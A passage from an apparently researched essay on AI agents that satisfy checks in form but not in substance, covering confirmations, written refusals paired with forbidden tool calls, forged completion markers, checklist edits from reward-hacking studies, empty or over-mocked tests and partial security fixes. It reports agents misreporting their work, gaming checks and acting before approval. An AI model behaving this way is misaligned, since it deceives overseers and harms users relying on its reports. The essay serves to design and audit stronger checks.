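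Almost every run would therefore pass a rule that requires agents to verify their work before finishing, so passing it is poor evidence that the work is correct. The verification is still not vacuous compliance, because checking and repairing improved the answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

### Confirmations

A requirement to ask the user for confirmation is also a rule about order, but the result comes from a person. The agent must ask, receive a yes and only then act. It can fail in the same ways as with a verification. It can skip the question, as the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails did, ask about one thing and do another, or act without an answer.

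Even when an agent waits for confirmation, its question has to give the user enough information to recognize when to say no. For example, an agent about to email a project update to a list called "partners" might ask, "Send the update to partners?" The user thinks of the four colleagues she works with, but the list has 412 addresses, most of them outside the company. The agent would have asked the same question about a list of four, so her answer can't take the difference into account unless she already knows who is on the list.

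A simple way to test a confirmation message is to change the dangerous detail and see whether the message changes too. A message that passes would include what the action affects, how much of it, whether the user can undo it, and anything she would not expect from her own request. In the email case, "412 recipients, 390 of them external" gives the user most of what she needs to know. Ideally the software takes these numbers from the command that is about to run, because an agent that has misunderstood the list will describe it wrongly.

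Nobody seems to have published how often agents ask a question and then proceed before the user replies. A log with the times of the question, the reply and the action would be enough to measure it. The closest figures come from Liu and colleagues, who counted runs in which the agent took the critical action and then claimed to have held back. This happened in 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained. On tasks that involved changing something, the rates were 10.1% for GPT-5.1 and 8.6% for GPT-5.2.

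In one task, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but her instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven of the models were right to ask about the contradiction, but they asked only after cancelling the flight, which left the user without a booking.

Habitual approval is the other large gap in the evidence. There appear to be no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. But users have a clear incentive to do so. If an agent asks fifty times a day and the user should refuse one request a month, she approves about a thousand harmless requests for each harmful one. An operator who wants her to read the important one has to remove most of the others. The operator could test whether she reads them by occasionally inserting a request that she ought to refuse but that would do no harm if approved.

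Agents may respond better to this kind of interruption than people do. In one setting that Elkoussy and Perez tested, a program blocked any tool call that broke a rule and returned a warning, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. The warning was in effect a confirmation request to the agent. Agents rarely repeated the call, and compliance improved in five of the seven models. The tools only did arithmetic and had names like `tool_a`, so the agents had little reason to insist. The result still shows that an agent can change its behavior after a warning it is free to override.

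### Refusals in words only

An agent can refuse a request in its written reply while carrying it out through a tool. A model's turn can contain both text for the user and a command for the software, and the software usually runs the command regardless of the text. An auditor who reads only the text sees a refusal.

*When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports that agents using several state-of-the-art models repeatedly wrote refusals that matched the policy and still proposed unsafe actions. Blocking those actions did not necessarily stop the agents from proposing them, so the block may be the only reason no harm occurred.

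Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured the problem in six frontier models. They set up mock tools in fields such as medicine, finance and law, and tested the models mainly with jailbreaks, requests designed to get round a model's safety training. In one example, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried and exported the protected data. About a third of the 13,533 jailbreak runs used a system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer, that told the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool. In 219 of those runs, the model refused in writing but also made a forbidden call.

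The study scored the final message, after all the tool calls had finished. Some of the 219 refusals may therefore have come after the forbidden action, when the agent had already seen the data and then declined to share it. This is better than sharing the data, but a late refusal doesn't help if the forbidden action was a wire transfer that has already been made.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) avoids the question of timing by looking at single turns. Of the harmful calls that open-weight models made, 33.6% came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. The figure excludes cases where the model refused and did not make the call, so it does not show what share of refusals are false.

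Two other studies compare separate runs, with and without tools, so they don't show an agent contradicting itself within a run. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on matched versions of the same harmful requests. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) found perfect compliance in text from two models, but violation rates of up to 85% in the same financial scenarios once they could act. Both studies show that a refusal in a chat test is weak evidence about what the model will do as an agent.

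Some of Gupta and colleagues' tools require an approval ticket, and their scoring program treats a call as unsafe if the ticket field is missing, blank or filled with something like "skip_approval". This rule catches the crudest kind of vacuous compliance, but as worded it would accept an invented ticket number, since detecting one would require checking it against a list of real tickets.

Instructions can change what an agent does. When Gupta and colleagues added explicit safety reminders to the system prompt, the share of refused requests that still led to unsafe calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. But an auditor cannot rely on the agent's own statement of what it has done or will do.

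An auditor who reads only the agent's text also makes the opposite error. In 17.8% of the runs where Liu and colleagues wanted the agent to hold back, the agent took no critical action but never said that it had stopped. The auditor would count these runs as failures to refuse, although the agent did no harm. They outnumbered the runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have held back by almost seven to one.

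Discarding every tool call in a turn that contains a refusal would stop the clearest contradictions, in which an agent refuses an action and then takes it. It would also block the listing when an agent writes "I can't delete the archive, but I'll list its contents." To avoid this, the program would have to work out which action the agent refused.

### Disclaimers and warnings

A disclaimer doesn't change the agent's action, but it is meant to change what the reader does with the result. Its usefulness depends on when it appears. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 answers are wrong. If all 1,000 carry the line "AI can make mistakes", each answer a reader sees has a 10% chance of being wrong, just as it would without the line. The line may be useful the first time to a reader who did not know that the agent makes mistakes, but it doesn't help her choose which answers to check.

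Now suppose the agent warns on 60 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones. An answer with a warning has a 57% chance of being wrong (60 of 105), and an answer without one has a 4.5% chance (40 of 895). The reader can find most of the errors by checking only the 105 answers with warnings. The agent is no more accurate than before, and the wording of the warning could be the same. The warning is useful because it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

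That calculation assumes that readers pay attention to warnings, and there is little evidence about the warnings agents attach to their own harmful or unreliable output. Researchers tend to write scoring rules for these warnings instead of studying them. Gupta and colleagues count a harmful answer with a disclaimer as compliance with the harmful request. Liu and colleagues do not count verbal hedging as abstention if the agent has carried out the critical action. Both rules seem right for measuring harm, but neither study reports how often the harm came with a disclaimer.

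Liu and colleagues describe a clear example. GPT-5.4 came across a document labelled "Confidential – Embargoed", repeated the label in its response and then produced the protected content. The model had identified the relevant fact, but mentioning it to the user did not help whoever had imposed the embargo.

When some rules about an agent's wording are much easier to check than others, compliance with the easy ones can hide failures on the rest. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) examined a GPT-4o agent that guided people through four days of reflection on their careers. They compared all 17,930 turns of its conversations, including the participants' side, with its instructions. The agent kept to easily checked rules such as a limit on the length of replies. Its instructions also told it not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised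 participants in half of its turns and almost never challenged them.

A length limit may simply be easier to follow than an instruction to be warm but not too agreeable. It is also easier to check, but the study does not show that the agent behaved well only where someone was grading it, and nothing suggests that it was responding to a check. Either way, an operator who monitors only reply length will see a compliant agent and miss its failure to follow the instructions that were meant to help people.

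The most obvious violation in the audit, the agent's praise, was not linked to any outcome that Nepal and colleagues measured. But participants reported more doubt about their careers at the end if the agent had more often pressed them to decide and asked again when they hesitated. This link does not establish a cause, because people who hesitated more may have drawn more of these demands. It is still a reason to count repeated questions as a drawback when designing confirmations.

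### Checklists and completion markers

One of the earliest examples of vacuous compliance in language models involved a checklist. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., Anthropic, 2024) trained models in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming a task. Some models that had learned to flatter later edited a checklist to make unfinished tasks appear finished, although they had not been trained on that task. The environments were designed to make gaming possible, so the result shows that this behaviour can spread from one task to another but doesn't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

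Later reports, including Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, describe agents that forge completion markers. The behaviour can also arise without any reward for it. In a case described by TechNewsWorld, the software around a model compressed the model's history, which removed the direct evidence that tools had run and left only written descriptions of finished actions. The software also added tool-use markers as plain text. After seeing many descriptions with markers, the model began to produce both without doing the work. Its false reports then went into its memory, where they served as further examples.

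According to *Task-State Governance* (2026), agents that operate ordinary software through its screens often report success too early because they treat writing a completion marker as if it had changed something. The paper's remedy is a separate verifier that shares none of the agent's reasoning and examines new screenshots of the application. The verifier requires visible evidence that the agent made the change, so the agent cannot take credit for a setting that was already correct. It also checks that protected fields still show the same values.

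## Tests and security fixes that cannot catch the fault

When a coding agent reports that it has fixed something, it can supply evidence in the form of a software test. A test is a short program that runs part of a larger program and compares the result with what it should be. The line that makes the comparison is the *assertion*, and the test fails if the assertion is false. This test, written in Python like the other examples below, checks a function that adds 20% sales tax:

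```python
def test_add_tax():
    assert add_tax(100) == 120
```

Many teams accept a change only if it includes tests and every test passes. Changes usually arrive as *pull requests*, proposals to merge new code into a project, and software runs the project's tests on each one. The requirement guards against code that is wrong now and against somebody breaking it later without noticing. It is also cheap to enforce, because a program can easily see that a pull request contains a test file and that nothing failed. It is much harder to tell whether anything could have failed. If the agent wrote both the code and the test, the check is also self-attested. (Agents can exploit tests written by other people too, but that is a separate problem.)

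### Forms of empty test

The simplest empty test has no assertion:

```python
def test_refund():
    refund(order, 50)
```

This test fails only if `refund` crashes. It passes if the function refunds $5 or $5,000.

Another kind has an assertion that is always true, which can be hard to spot:

```python
def test_refund_amount():
    refund(order, 50)
    assert (order.refunded == 50, "wrong amount")
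```

The author meant to compare the amounts and supply an error message, but the brackets turn the comparison and the message into a pair, which Python always treats as true. Python prints a warning, but the test passes whatever the amount.

An assertion inside a loop may never run:

```python
def test_no_refund_exceeds_limit():
    for r in refunds_made_today():
        assert r.amount <= 500
```

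A new test database contains no refunds, so the loop has nothing to check and the test passes. The empty ledger passed its check for the same reason. Asserting that the list is not empty would fix this.

Tests often use a stand-in for part of the program, called a *mock*, which returns a fixed answer. There are good reasons for this. For example, a test of a payment function should not move real money. But a mock can also replace the very thing that the test is supposed to examine:

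```python
def test_manager_approval():
    with patch("shop.manager_approves", return_value=True):
        assert shop.manager_approves(order)
```

This test replaces the approval function with one that always returns True, and then checks that it returns True.

The last form is the hardest to recognise, because it can contain a precise assertion. Suppose that a shop's policy is to charge a 10% restocking fee, but its code charges 1% by mistake. An agent runs the code on a $200 order, gets a fee of $2 and writes:

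```python
def test_restocking_fee():
    assert restocking_fee(200) == 2
```

The test records what the code does now, including the fault, so it will fail when somebody corrects the fee to $20. Recording existing behaviour is sensible when a programmer wants to reorganise old code without changing what it does, but it cannot show that the code was right. Language models often write assertions of this kind, according to the literature reviewed in *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026). The danger is greatest when a fault has already got past a project's own tests. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reproduces that situation by planting only faults that the existing tests miss.

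A program can find some empty tests by looking for patterns in their code. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models rebuild programs from scratch, lists such patterns. The ones it rates most severe include a missing assertion, an error handler that hides failures, and a test that writes the file it then compares its output with. It gives a lower rating to a loop with no check on the length of the list, presumably because such a loop tests nothing only when the list is empty.

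### A refund test and four planted faults

In this hypothetical example, a shop's software must refuse any refund above $500. One function compares the amount with the limit, and another makes the refund:

```python
LIMIT = 500

def within_limit(amount):
    return amount <= LIMIT

def refund(order, amount):
    if not within_limit(amount):
        raise RefundRefused
    order.refunded += amount
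```

The shop asks an agent to add a test for the limit, and the agent writes this:

```python
def test_refund_checks_limit():
    order = Order()
    with patch("shop.within_limit", return_value=True) as check:
        refund(order, 50)
    check.assert_called_once_with(50)
    assert order.refunded == 50
```

The test replaces the limit check with a mock that approves every amount. It then confirms that `refund` asked the mock about $50 and that the order shows a refund of $50. That is more than many tests do, but it does not protect the limit. To see this, plant the following faults one at a time and run the test after each:

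- **Wrong limit.** Someone types 5000 instead of 500.
- **Dropped cents.** `within_limit` ignores the cents, so $500.99 counts as $500.
- **Ignored answer.** `refund` calls `within_limit` but goes ahead whatever the answer.
- **Late check.** `refund` adds the money to the order first and checks the limit afterwards.

The test passes every time. The wrong limit and the dropped cents are in code that the mock replaces, so they have no effect. The ignored answer and the late check matter only when `within_limit` returns False, which the mock never does.

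The obvious repair is to remove the mock and attempt a refund that is too large:

```python
def test_refund_refuses_large_amount():
    order = Order()
    with raises(RefundRefused):
        refund(order, 600)
```

This test passes only if `refund` raises the error `RefundRefused`. It catches two of the faults. It misses the dropped cents because $600 is over the limit with or without them, and it misses the late check because the function does raise the error, though only after making the refund. A better test uses the smallest amount above the limit and also looks at the order:

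```python
def test_refund_refuses_amount_just_above_limit():
    order = Order()
    with raises(RefundRefused):
        refund(order, 500.01)
    assert order.refunded == 0
```

| Planted fault | Test with the mock | Refund of $600 | Refund of $500.01, order checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong limit | missed | caught | caught |
| Dropped cents | missed | missed | caught |
| Ignored answer | missed | caught | caught |
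| Late check | missed | missed | caught |
| Caught | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Even the last test would pass if `refund` refused everything, so the shop also needs a test that a refund of exactly $500 goes through.

A simpler measure of test quality, such as a program that classifies tests by their assertions, would probably rate the test with the mock as strong, because the test compares a value exactly. A coverage report, which lists the lines of code that ran during the tests, would have been more helpful, because it would have shown that neither the comparison with the limit nor the line that refuses a refund ran. But it would not have distinguished the $600 test from the $500.01 test, because both run the same lines of the shop's code.

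### What agents write in real projects

Banik and colleagues used assertions to classify the tests in 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had made in 2,807 public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. For each test file in each pull request, they combined all the changes into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches. A program then searched the added lines for assertions. The program counted a patch as strong if, for instance, it compared a value or tested for a particular error. It counted a patch as weak if the patch had no assertion, or only checked that something existed, that a condition was true, that the code had called a mock, or that the output matched a saved copy.

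By this measure, 80.2% of the patches were weak. This figure is easy to misread because the program checked only the added lines. If an agent renames a function and updates a test to match, the patch may contain no new assertions even though the test file has many. New test files avoid this problem because all their content is in the patch. Among those, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex also made 65% of all pull requests, so the overall figure mostly reflects Codex as it was in mid-2025.

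A weak assertion may also be all that a test needs. `assert is_valid(card)` counts as weak because it compares no value, but if a function returns only true or false, there is no other value to compare. Sometimes the assertion is in a shared helper function, or an older test already covers the same behaviour. The classification can also overrate a test, because a strong assertion may check the wrong thing, as in the refund example.

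Banik and colleagues have no human baseline. The nearest one comes from *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), which studied 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. It compared pull requests that showed traces of an agent with others from the same project, allowing for size. Tests added with an agent's help had 1.71 times the odds of including an assertion or some other way of deciding whether the test had passed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents write empty tests and people don't. However, developers had worked with the agent on many of these pull requests, and the study left out any pull requests that the project did not accept.

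In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared the assertions in agents' and people's Python test files, expecting a clear gap in quality. The files came from the same collection of pull requests that Banik and colleagues used. In a random sample of agents' files, 14.63% of the assertions were weak, compared with 11.92% in people's files.

This is compatible with the 80.2%, because the two studies counted different things. Jhanglani and colleagues took percentages of assertions, so files with no assertions did not affect the result. The result also does not show that agents and people test equally well, because the program that read the files could not properly interpret the plain `assert` statements that many Python projects use. It found assertions in only 1,730 of the 24,941 human files and 4,046 of the 24,941 sampled agent files. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge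 that this invalidates a direct comparison. They also found that agents more often tested unusual inputs; 27.7% of the agents' files tried zero, for example, compared with 11.2% of the human files.

The difference is clearer for mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 in 2,168 projects. It identified mocks by searching test files for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake". Among commits that changed tests, 36% of the agents' commits added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest.

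Part of that gap comes from which projects use agents. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the typical shares were 36% for agents and 28% for others. In projects with 10 to 49, they were 27% and 24%, a difference that Hora and Robbes call negligible. They also counted every new mock, including those that stand in for outside services such as a bank or a weather service, so the figures do not show how many mocks replaced the code under test. Some projects, such as the home-automation project Home Assistant, tell agents to mock outside services. Another, browser-use, told agents to mock only language models, but two of the five agent commits that added mocks there seem to have broken that rule.

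*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examines test coverage in 4,882 agent pull requests, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of those that changed the program, 49.6% also changed tests. For 669 merged pull requests that changed both, the researchers could run the project's tests with and without the agent's changes to them, so any increase in the number of newly added lines that ran was due to the agent's test changes.

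Test coverage of the new lines increased in only 35.9% of the Java cases and 22.5% of the Python cases. In Java, a common reason for the lack of a gain was that the existing tests already ran every new line, so coverage could not rise. That explained just 8% of the Python cases without a gain. In 74.8% of those Python cases, the agent had added tests, but they ran none of the new lines that the older tests had missed. Such a pull request satisfies a rule that every change must include new tests without increasing coverage. The agent's tests may still be useful, for instance if they check a result that the older tests ignored.

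The untested lines often dealt with errors. Of the new lines that raise an error, 67.5% in Java and 82.3% in Python were never run by a test. A safety limit often depends on such a line, for example `raise RefundRefused`.

Dipongkor and colleagues did not compare agents with people. In the 95 projects that Milanese and colleagues could build, they found no difference in how well tests covered the changes made with and without agents. But in pull requests that changed only tests, the tests written with an agent's help covered 11.1 percentage points less of the code they used, although this result comes from only 11 projects.

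These studies also do not record whether anyone had required a test. An agent that adds a weak test on its own initiative is not complying vacuously, because there was no check to satisfy. The studies therefore measure the quality of agents' tests, not the rate of vacuous compliance.

### How many planted faults agents' tests catch

Planting faults, as in the refund example, gives a more direct answer than counting assertions or lines. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) used this method on code that 18 recent models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects. They planted 1,962 small faults, such as a changed number or a deleted statement, and ran various sets of tests on each.

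The tests that the agents added or edited caught 68.1% of the planted faults. The older tests in the same files caught 45.6%, but they are a weak baseline because people wrote them before the new code existed. The benchmark's own tests, which include those that developers wrote for the real fix, are a fairer baseline and caught 77.1%. The agents' complete test files, including the older tests, caught 79.7%. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) points out that some planted changes make no difference to what a program does, so no set of tests should be expected to reach 100%.

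So most of these tests were substantive, and overall they were about as good at catching faults as the developers' tests. But Goel and colleagues included only patches that had solved the task. An agent that misunderstands a problem may write a test with the same misunderstanding, and this experiment could not detect that. Some tests may also have caught nothing, since the result is an average.

The agents rarely confirmed that their tests could fail. A programmer can show that a new test detects a fault by running it before the fix, seeing it fail, and then seeing it pass afterwards. Goel and colleagues found a record of this in only 8.7% of the patches that edited tests. The rate was 38.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 0.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. A test without such a record may still work, but the agent had less evidence that it did.

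People who review these tests may not notice whether the assertions are weak or strong. *All Smoke, No Alarm* reports that projects merged 72.6% of the pull requests with only weak assertions and 59.7% of those with several kinds of strong assertion. The pull requests with several strong kinds tended to be larger and to belong to more popular projects. After adjusting for such differences, strong assertions were associated with a somewhat better chance of acceptance, but projects did not consistently reject weak tests. Careful reading may not be enough either, judging by the title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026).

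### Security fixes that leave the protection missing

A security fix can have the same weakness as a test with a misplaced mock. The agent strengthens one part of the program and its own test shows an attack failing, but the needed protection is still missing. *SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' security fixes in 353 small software projects that language models had built with planted security flaws. An agent received the project's description and code but had to find the flaws itself. It passed only if hidden tests showed that the planned attacks no longer worked and that the program still did its job.

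The researchers tested nine models, each in two agent frameworks. The best combination, GLM-5.3 with the framework Terminus-2, passed 28.33% of the tasks. Most agents still improved the code. The flawed projects scored an average of 44.5 out of 100 on the hidden tests, and the averages after the agents' repairs ranged from 50.87 to 76.43. In a review of 253 failed attempts, the most common problem (37.9%) was that the agent had protected some of the affected code but left other routes to the flaw open. In another 22.9%, the agent had misidentified the flaw or its location, and in 20.6% it had missed a rule of the application, such as who may do what.

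SecProbe selects and generates tasks that help separate stronger agents from weaker ones, and each project has at least three flaws, all of which the agent must fix. The 28.33% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents succeed at ordinary security repairs. No people attempted the tasks, so there is no human baseline. The hidden tests may also be too lenient, since experts judged 8 of 100 passing patches incomplete.

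One project was a file server that should have served only registered callers. GPT-5.6 Sol made a real improvement by blocking access to files outside the permitted folder. But it kept an exception for any caller whose name began with "public-", so an unregistered caller named "public-guest" could still read a restricted file. In another project, Claude Opus 4.8 limited the kinds of stored data that a program would load, but left the maximum size of a number far too high.

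In one case, Opus 4.8 wrote the test itself. The program it was working on accepts changes to its settings. Each request must include the current version number of the settings, which stops people from overwriting changes they haven't seen, and a *nonce*, a value that should work only once so that an attacker can't reuse it. The program did not check whether a nonce had already been used, and Opus left that flaw in place. It then added a test that sends the same request twice and expects the second to fail with error 409, which signals a conflict. The test passed, but only because the first request had made the version number out of date, so it could not show whether the program rejects reused nonces.

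The error came from the second request's out-of-date version number, not from the nonce. The first request had changed the settings and so moved them to a new version. When the researchers sent a request with the used nonce and the current version number, the program accepted it and changed a setting from 22 to 99.

| Request | Version number | Nonce | Program after the agent's fix | Correct program |
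|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | current | new | accepts | accepts |
| Exact repeat (the agent's test) | out of date | used | rejects | rejects |
| The researchers' test | current | used | accepts | rejects |

The agent's test would satisfy a rule that every fix must come with a test of the attack. But it would pass on both the correct program and the faulty one, so it provides no evidence about the nonce. Nothing suggests that Opus knew this, and it is harder to judge whether the agent could have done better than whether the test was empty.

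Luo and colleagues avoided the mistake by making everything in the request valid except the nonce, and by checking the setting itself as well as the error code. The same precaution applies to the refund test. Suppose the shop also refuses any refund larger than the price of the order, with the same error, and the test order cost $300. A refund of $500.01 would then fail even if somebody had removed the $500 limit. The test needs an order that cost more than $500.01, so that only the limit can stop the refund.

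## How to check what an action does instead of how it is worded

The researchers who exposed the reused nonce could tell a working fix from an empty one by whether a setting had changed. Anyone who designs a *semantic check*, a check on what an action means or does, first has to find a fact that separates the two in this way.

In this hypothetical example, a company lets an agent delete old project folders from a shared drive. The agent must back up each folder first, and a program allows the deletion if the word "backup" appears in the agent's log. The company can design a better check in four steps:

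1. Write down the harm. "The agent must make a backup" describes an act. The harm is that the company loses a file it later needs, so a backup has to outlast the deletion and somebody has to be able to open it.
2. Name an observable fact that differs between real and empty compliance. It helps to list some empty ways to comply. The agent could archive an empty folder, archive the wrong folder, or save the archive inside the folder that it is about to delete. In all three cases nobody could restore the files afterwards. The fact to look for is that every deleted file still exists, unchanged, somewhere else.
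3. Choose the cheapest check that detects this fact. A full trial recovery would detect it but takes a long time. Instead, a program can list the folder's files before the deletion, with a checksum for each (a short code calculated from the file's contents). It then compares the list with the archive and confirms that the archive is outside the folder.
4. Decide what happens when the check cannot tell.

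The last step, which people easily forget, is deciding what to do when the comparison can't finish. Suppose a file won't open. If it is the agent's archive, the program should reject the work and explain why, so that the agent can try again. If it is the checker's own list of checksums, the agent can't fix the problem, so the program should stop and alert a person. Because the error message may be the same in both cases, Bhardwaj and colleagues give their checks three verdicts (pass, reject and unable to judge) and choose between the last two based on who was responsible for the file. Whoever writes the check determines this in advance by listing the files that the agent may not change.

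Under their rule, missing or empty work never counts as "unable to judge". They had broken this rule in 24 of their own checkers, so an agent that produced a malformed data file ended the whole run instead of getting a chance to fix it.

The company also has to decide what the program does when the backup server does not respond. Here the program should hold the deletion, because it can be delayed a day. But when an action prevents harm, such as locking a hacked account, waiting may be more dangerous than acting.

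### Five kinds of check

The company could check its backups in at least five ways:

| Kind of check | What it tests here | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word match | The log contains "backup" | Any text with the word in it | Almost nothing |
| Parsed structure | A command to archive this folder comes before the command to delete it | An archive saved inside the folder | A parser for each command language |
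| Resulting state | The archive is outside the folder and matches the checksums | An archive on a disk that the company wipes every night | Access to the system and a record of what should be there |
| Counterfactual rerun | Recovery works with the archive and fails without it | Anything the trial recovery does not try | A copy of the system and at least two runs |
| Model judge | A language model decides from the log whether anyone could recover the files | Facts missing from the log, or a persuasive false account | A model call each time, and errors in both directions |

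Parsing has the same weakness with documents as with WHERE clauses. Bhardwaj and colleagues had agents write edits that met the letter of a requirement but defeated its intent. The agents were not shown the checker. One edit to a confidentiality agreement kept the required heading but cancelled the obligation in the text beneath it.

A check on the resulting state is hard to satisfy with words alone, because it does not depend on how the agent got there. But it has to cover everything that matters about the result. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) recounts an early failure of GenProg, a program that repaired code by trial and error. It was supposed to sort a list but returned an empty one, because the checker tested only whether the output was in order. An archive saved inside a folder that is about to be deleted is complete and readable until the deletion, so a check that runs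 beforehand also has to test where the archive is.

A counterfactual rerun removes the required element to see whether anything changes. Aletheia does this with permissions. For the backup, a program would delete the folder on a copy of the drive and attempt recovery twice, once with the archive and once without it. If both attempts fail, the archive protects nothing. If both succeed, the files already had another backup, though the new one may still be useful if the first fails. Unlike a recovery program, an agent varies from run to run, so a test that reruns the agent needs several repetitions before a difference is good evidence that the removed element mattered.

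A model judge is useful when nobody can write down the fact to look for, which is less common than it seems. Bhardwaj and colleagues turned "the objective is measurable" into a test for a numerical target, a unit and a deadline, and "the prose is readable" into an average of at most 25 words per sentence. Sentence length is only a proxy for readability, since short sentences can be nonsense. But anyone can read the rule and object to it, whereas a model judge produces a new interpretation of "readable" each time.

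### What fixed rules can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how many requirements ordinary code can enforce exactly. Such code, which they call a symbolic guardrail, applies a fixed rule to an agent's tool calls or messages without using a model. They examined the rules for three simulated agents: an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records.

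Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74%. For 88 of those 93, a simple method was enough, usually testing the values in a tool call before running it, such as checking that the customer owns a ticket before cancelling it. Other simple methods were fixed message templates and confirmations presented by the software instead of the agent. The other five requirements, all medical, needed something more elaborate, such as tracking where information goes.

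The remaining requirements concerned the agent's tone, made-up information, the order of topics in a conversation, and common sense. One common-sense requirement is that the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This rule can be enforced, but it again only matches a word, and an agent could satisfy it by telling the customer what to type.

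When the requirements appeared only in the agents' instructions, between 20% and 78% of runs broke at least one requirement that code could have enforced. The highest figure comes from medical tasks designed to provoke violations. With the guardrails on, no run broke any of these requirements, because the code rejected every call that would have. The agents also completed at least as many tasks as they did without guardrails. The car assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 72%, though some of the other gains were small enough to be chance. After reading the logs, Hong and colleagues suggest that the guardrails helped because a blocked call returns an error that identifies the broken rule, and the agent can then try something else.

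Those zero violations depend on where the code gets its values. For 6 of the 16 airline tools, the guardrail required an extra value from the agent. To cancel a ticket, the agent had to enter a user ID, which the code compared with the ticket owner's ID. An agent that looked up the owner's ID and entered it would pass, even if it was talking to someone else. As described, this is a self-attested check. Taking the ID from the customer's login would fix it.

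The 74% also applies only to clearly stated requirements, and language models wrote the medical ones for the study. Most agent benchmarks don't state clear requirements. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave the agent none, and another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

### Rules that hold because nothing happened

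A fixed rule can also hold because the situation it covers never arose. Model checking, the field that gave vacuity its name, has a standard test for this, called *vacuity detection*. The textbook example, used in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, is "every request is eventually followed by a grant":

G(request ⟹ F grant)

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". The test works as follows:

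1. Check the original rule. If it fails, the system has a fault and the question of vacuity does not arise.
2. If it holds, replace "grant" with "false", a statement that is never true. The new rule requires every request to be followed by something impossible, so it can hold only if there are no requests.
3. Check the new rule. If it still holds, the original rule held vacuously, because grants made no difference to the result. If it fails, the system can receive a request, and *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) treats this failure as evidence that the original rule did some work.
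4. Restore "grant" and replace "request" with "true". The new rule requires a grant to be on its way at every moment, whether or not anyone has asked. If it holds, the system hands out grants regardless of requests.

Each replacement makes the rule as hard to satisfy as possible, so if the rule still holds, it would hold with any other replacement, as Beer and colleagues' definition requires. *LASA* (2025), which applies vacuity checking to chip security rules that language models help to write, reports that the checking takes roughly the time of one check multiplied by the length of the rule. Rules that mention the same thing more than once are harder to test, and the verdict on them can depend on how they are worded.

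Model checking needs a model that covers every possible run of a system, and nobody has one for an AI agent. But the test also works on a record of a single run. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) adapts it to recorded signals from machines such as cars. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest using the test for checks on agents, but do not try it.

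Take the rule "every deletion follows a confirmation that names the rows". In a hypothetical table of 500 customer accounts, a user wants an agent to delete three test accounts, in rows 12, 15 and 31. For every row *r*, the rule requires

Deleted(*r*) ⟹ Confirmed(*r*)

where Confirmed(*r*) means that the user agreed to the deletion of row *r*, by number, before it happened. Replacing "Confirmed" with "false" gives "no row was deleted". Replacing "Deleted" with "true" gives "the user confirmed every row in the table". The table below applies both versions to five possible logs.

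| What the agent did | Original rule | "No row was deleted" | "Every row was confirmed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about rows 12, 15 and 31, got a yes and deleted them | holds | fails | fails |
| Deleted nothing | holds | holds | fails |
| Asked at the start whether it could delete any of rows 1 to 500, got a yes and deleted three | holds | fails | holds |
| Asked "Proceed with the clean-up?", got a yes and deleted three | fails | not needed | not needed |
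| Overwrote the three rows with blanks, which the log records as an update | holds | holds | fails |

Only the first log is good evidence that the agent asks properly. The second has nothing to check. The agent did nothing wrong, but an auditor who counts this run as compliant will overstate how reliably the agent confirms deletions. In the third, the user's agreement covered the whole table and so could not depend on which rows the agent chose. (If she had wanted the whole table emptied, the same result would be fine.)

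The fourth log shows the limit of the method. It would satisfy a weaker rule, "every deletion follows a confirmation", and would do so non-vacuously, because it contains both a deletion and a confirmation. Vacuity detection checks whether part of a rule affected the result. It cannot detect an uninformative question unless the rule specifies what the question must contain.

The last log gives the same three results as the one with no deletions, even though the data is gone. An auditor has to compare the table before and after to tell them apart. A good routine is to run the "no row was deleted" version on every log that passes, and to look for missing or blanked data wherever that version holds.

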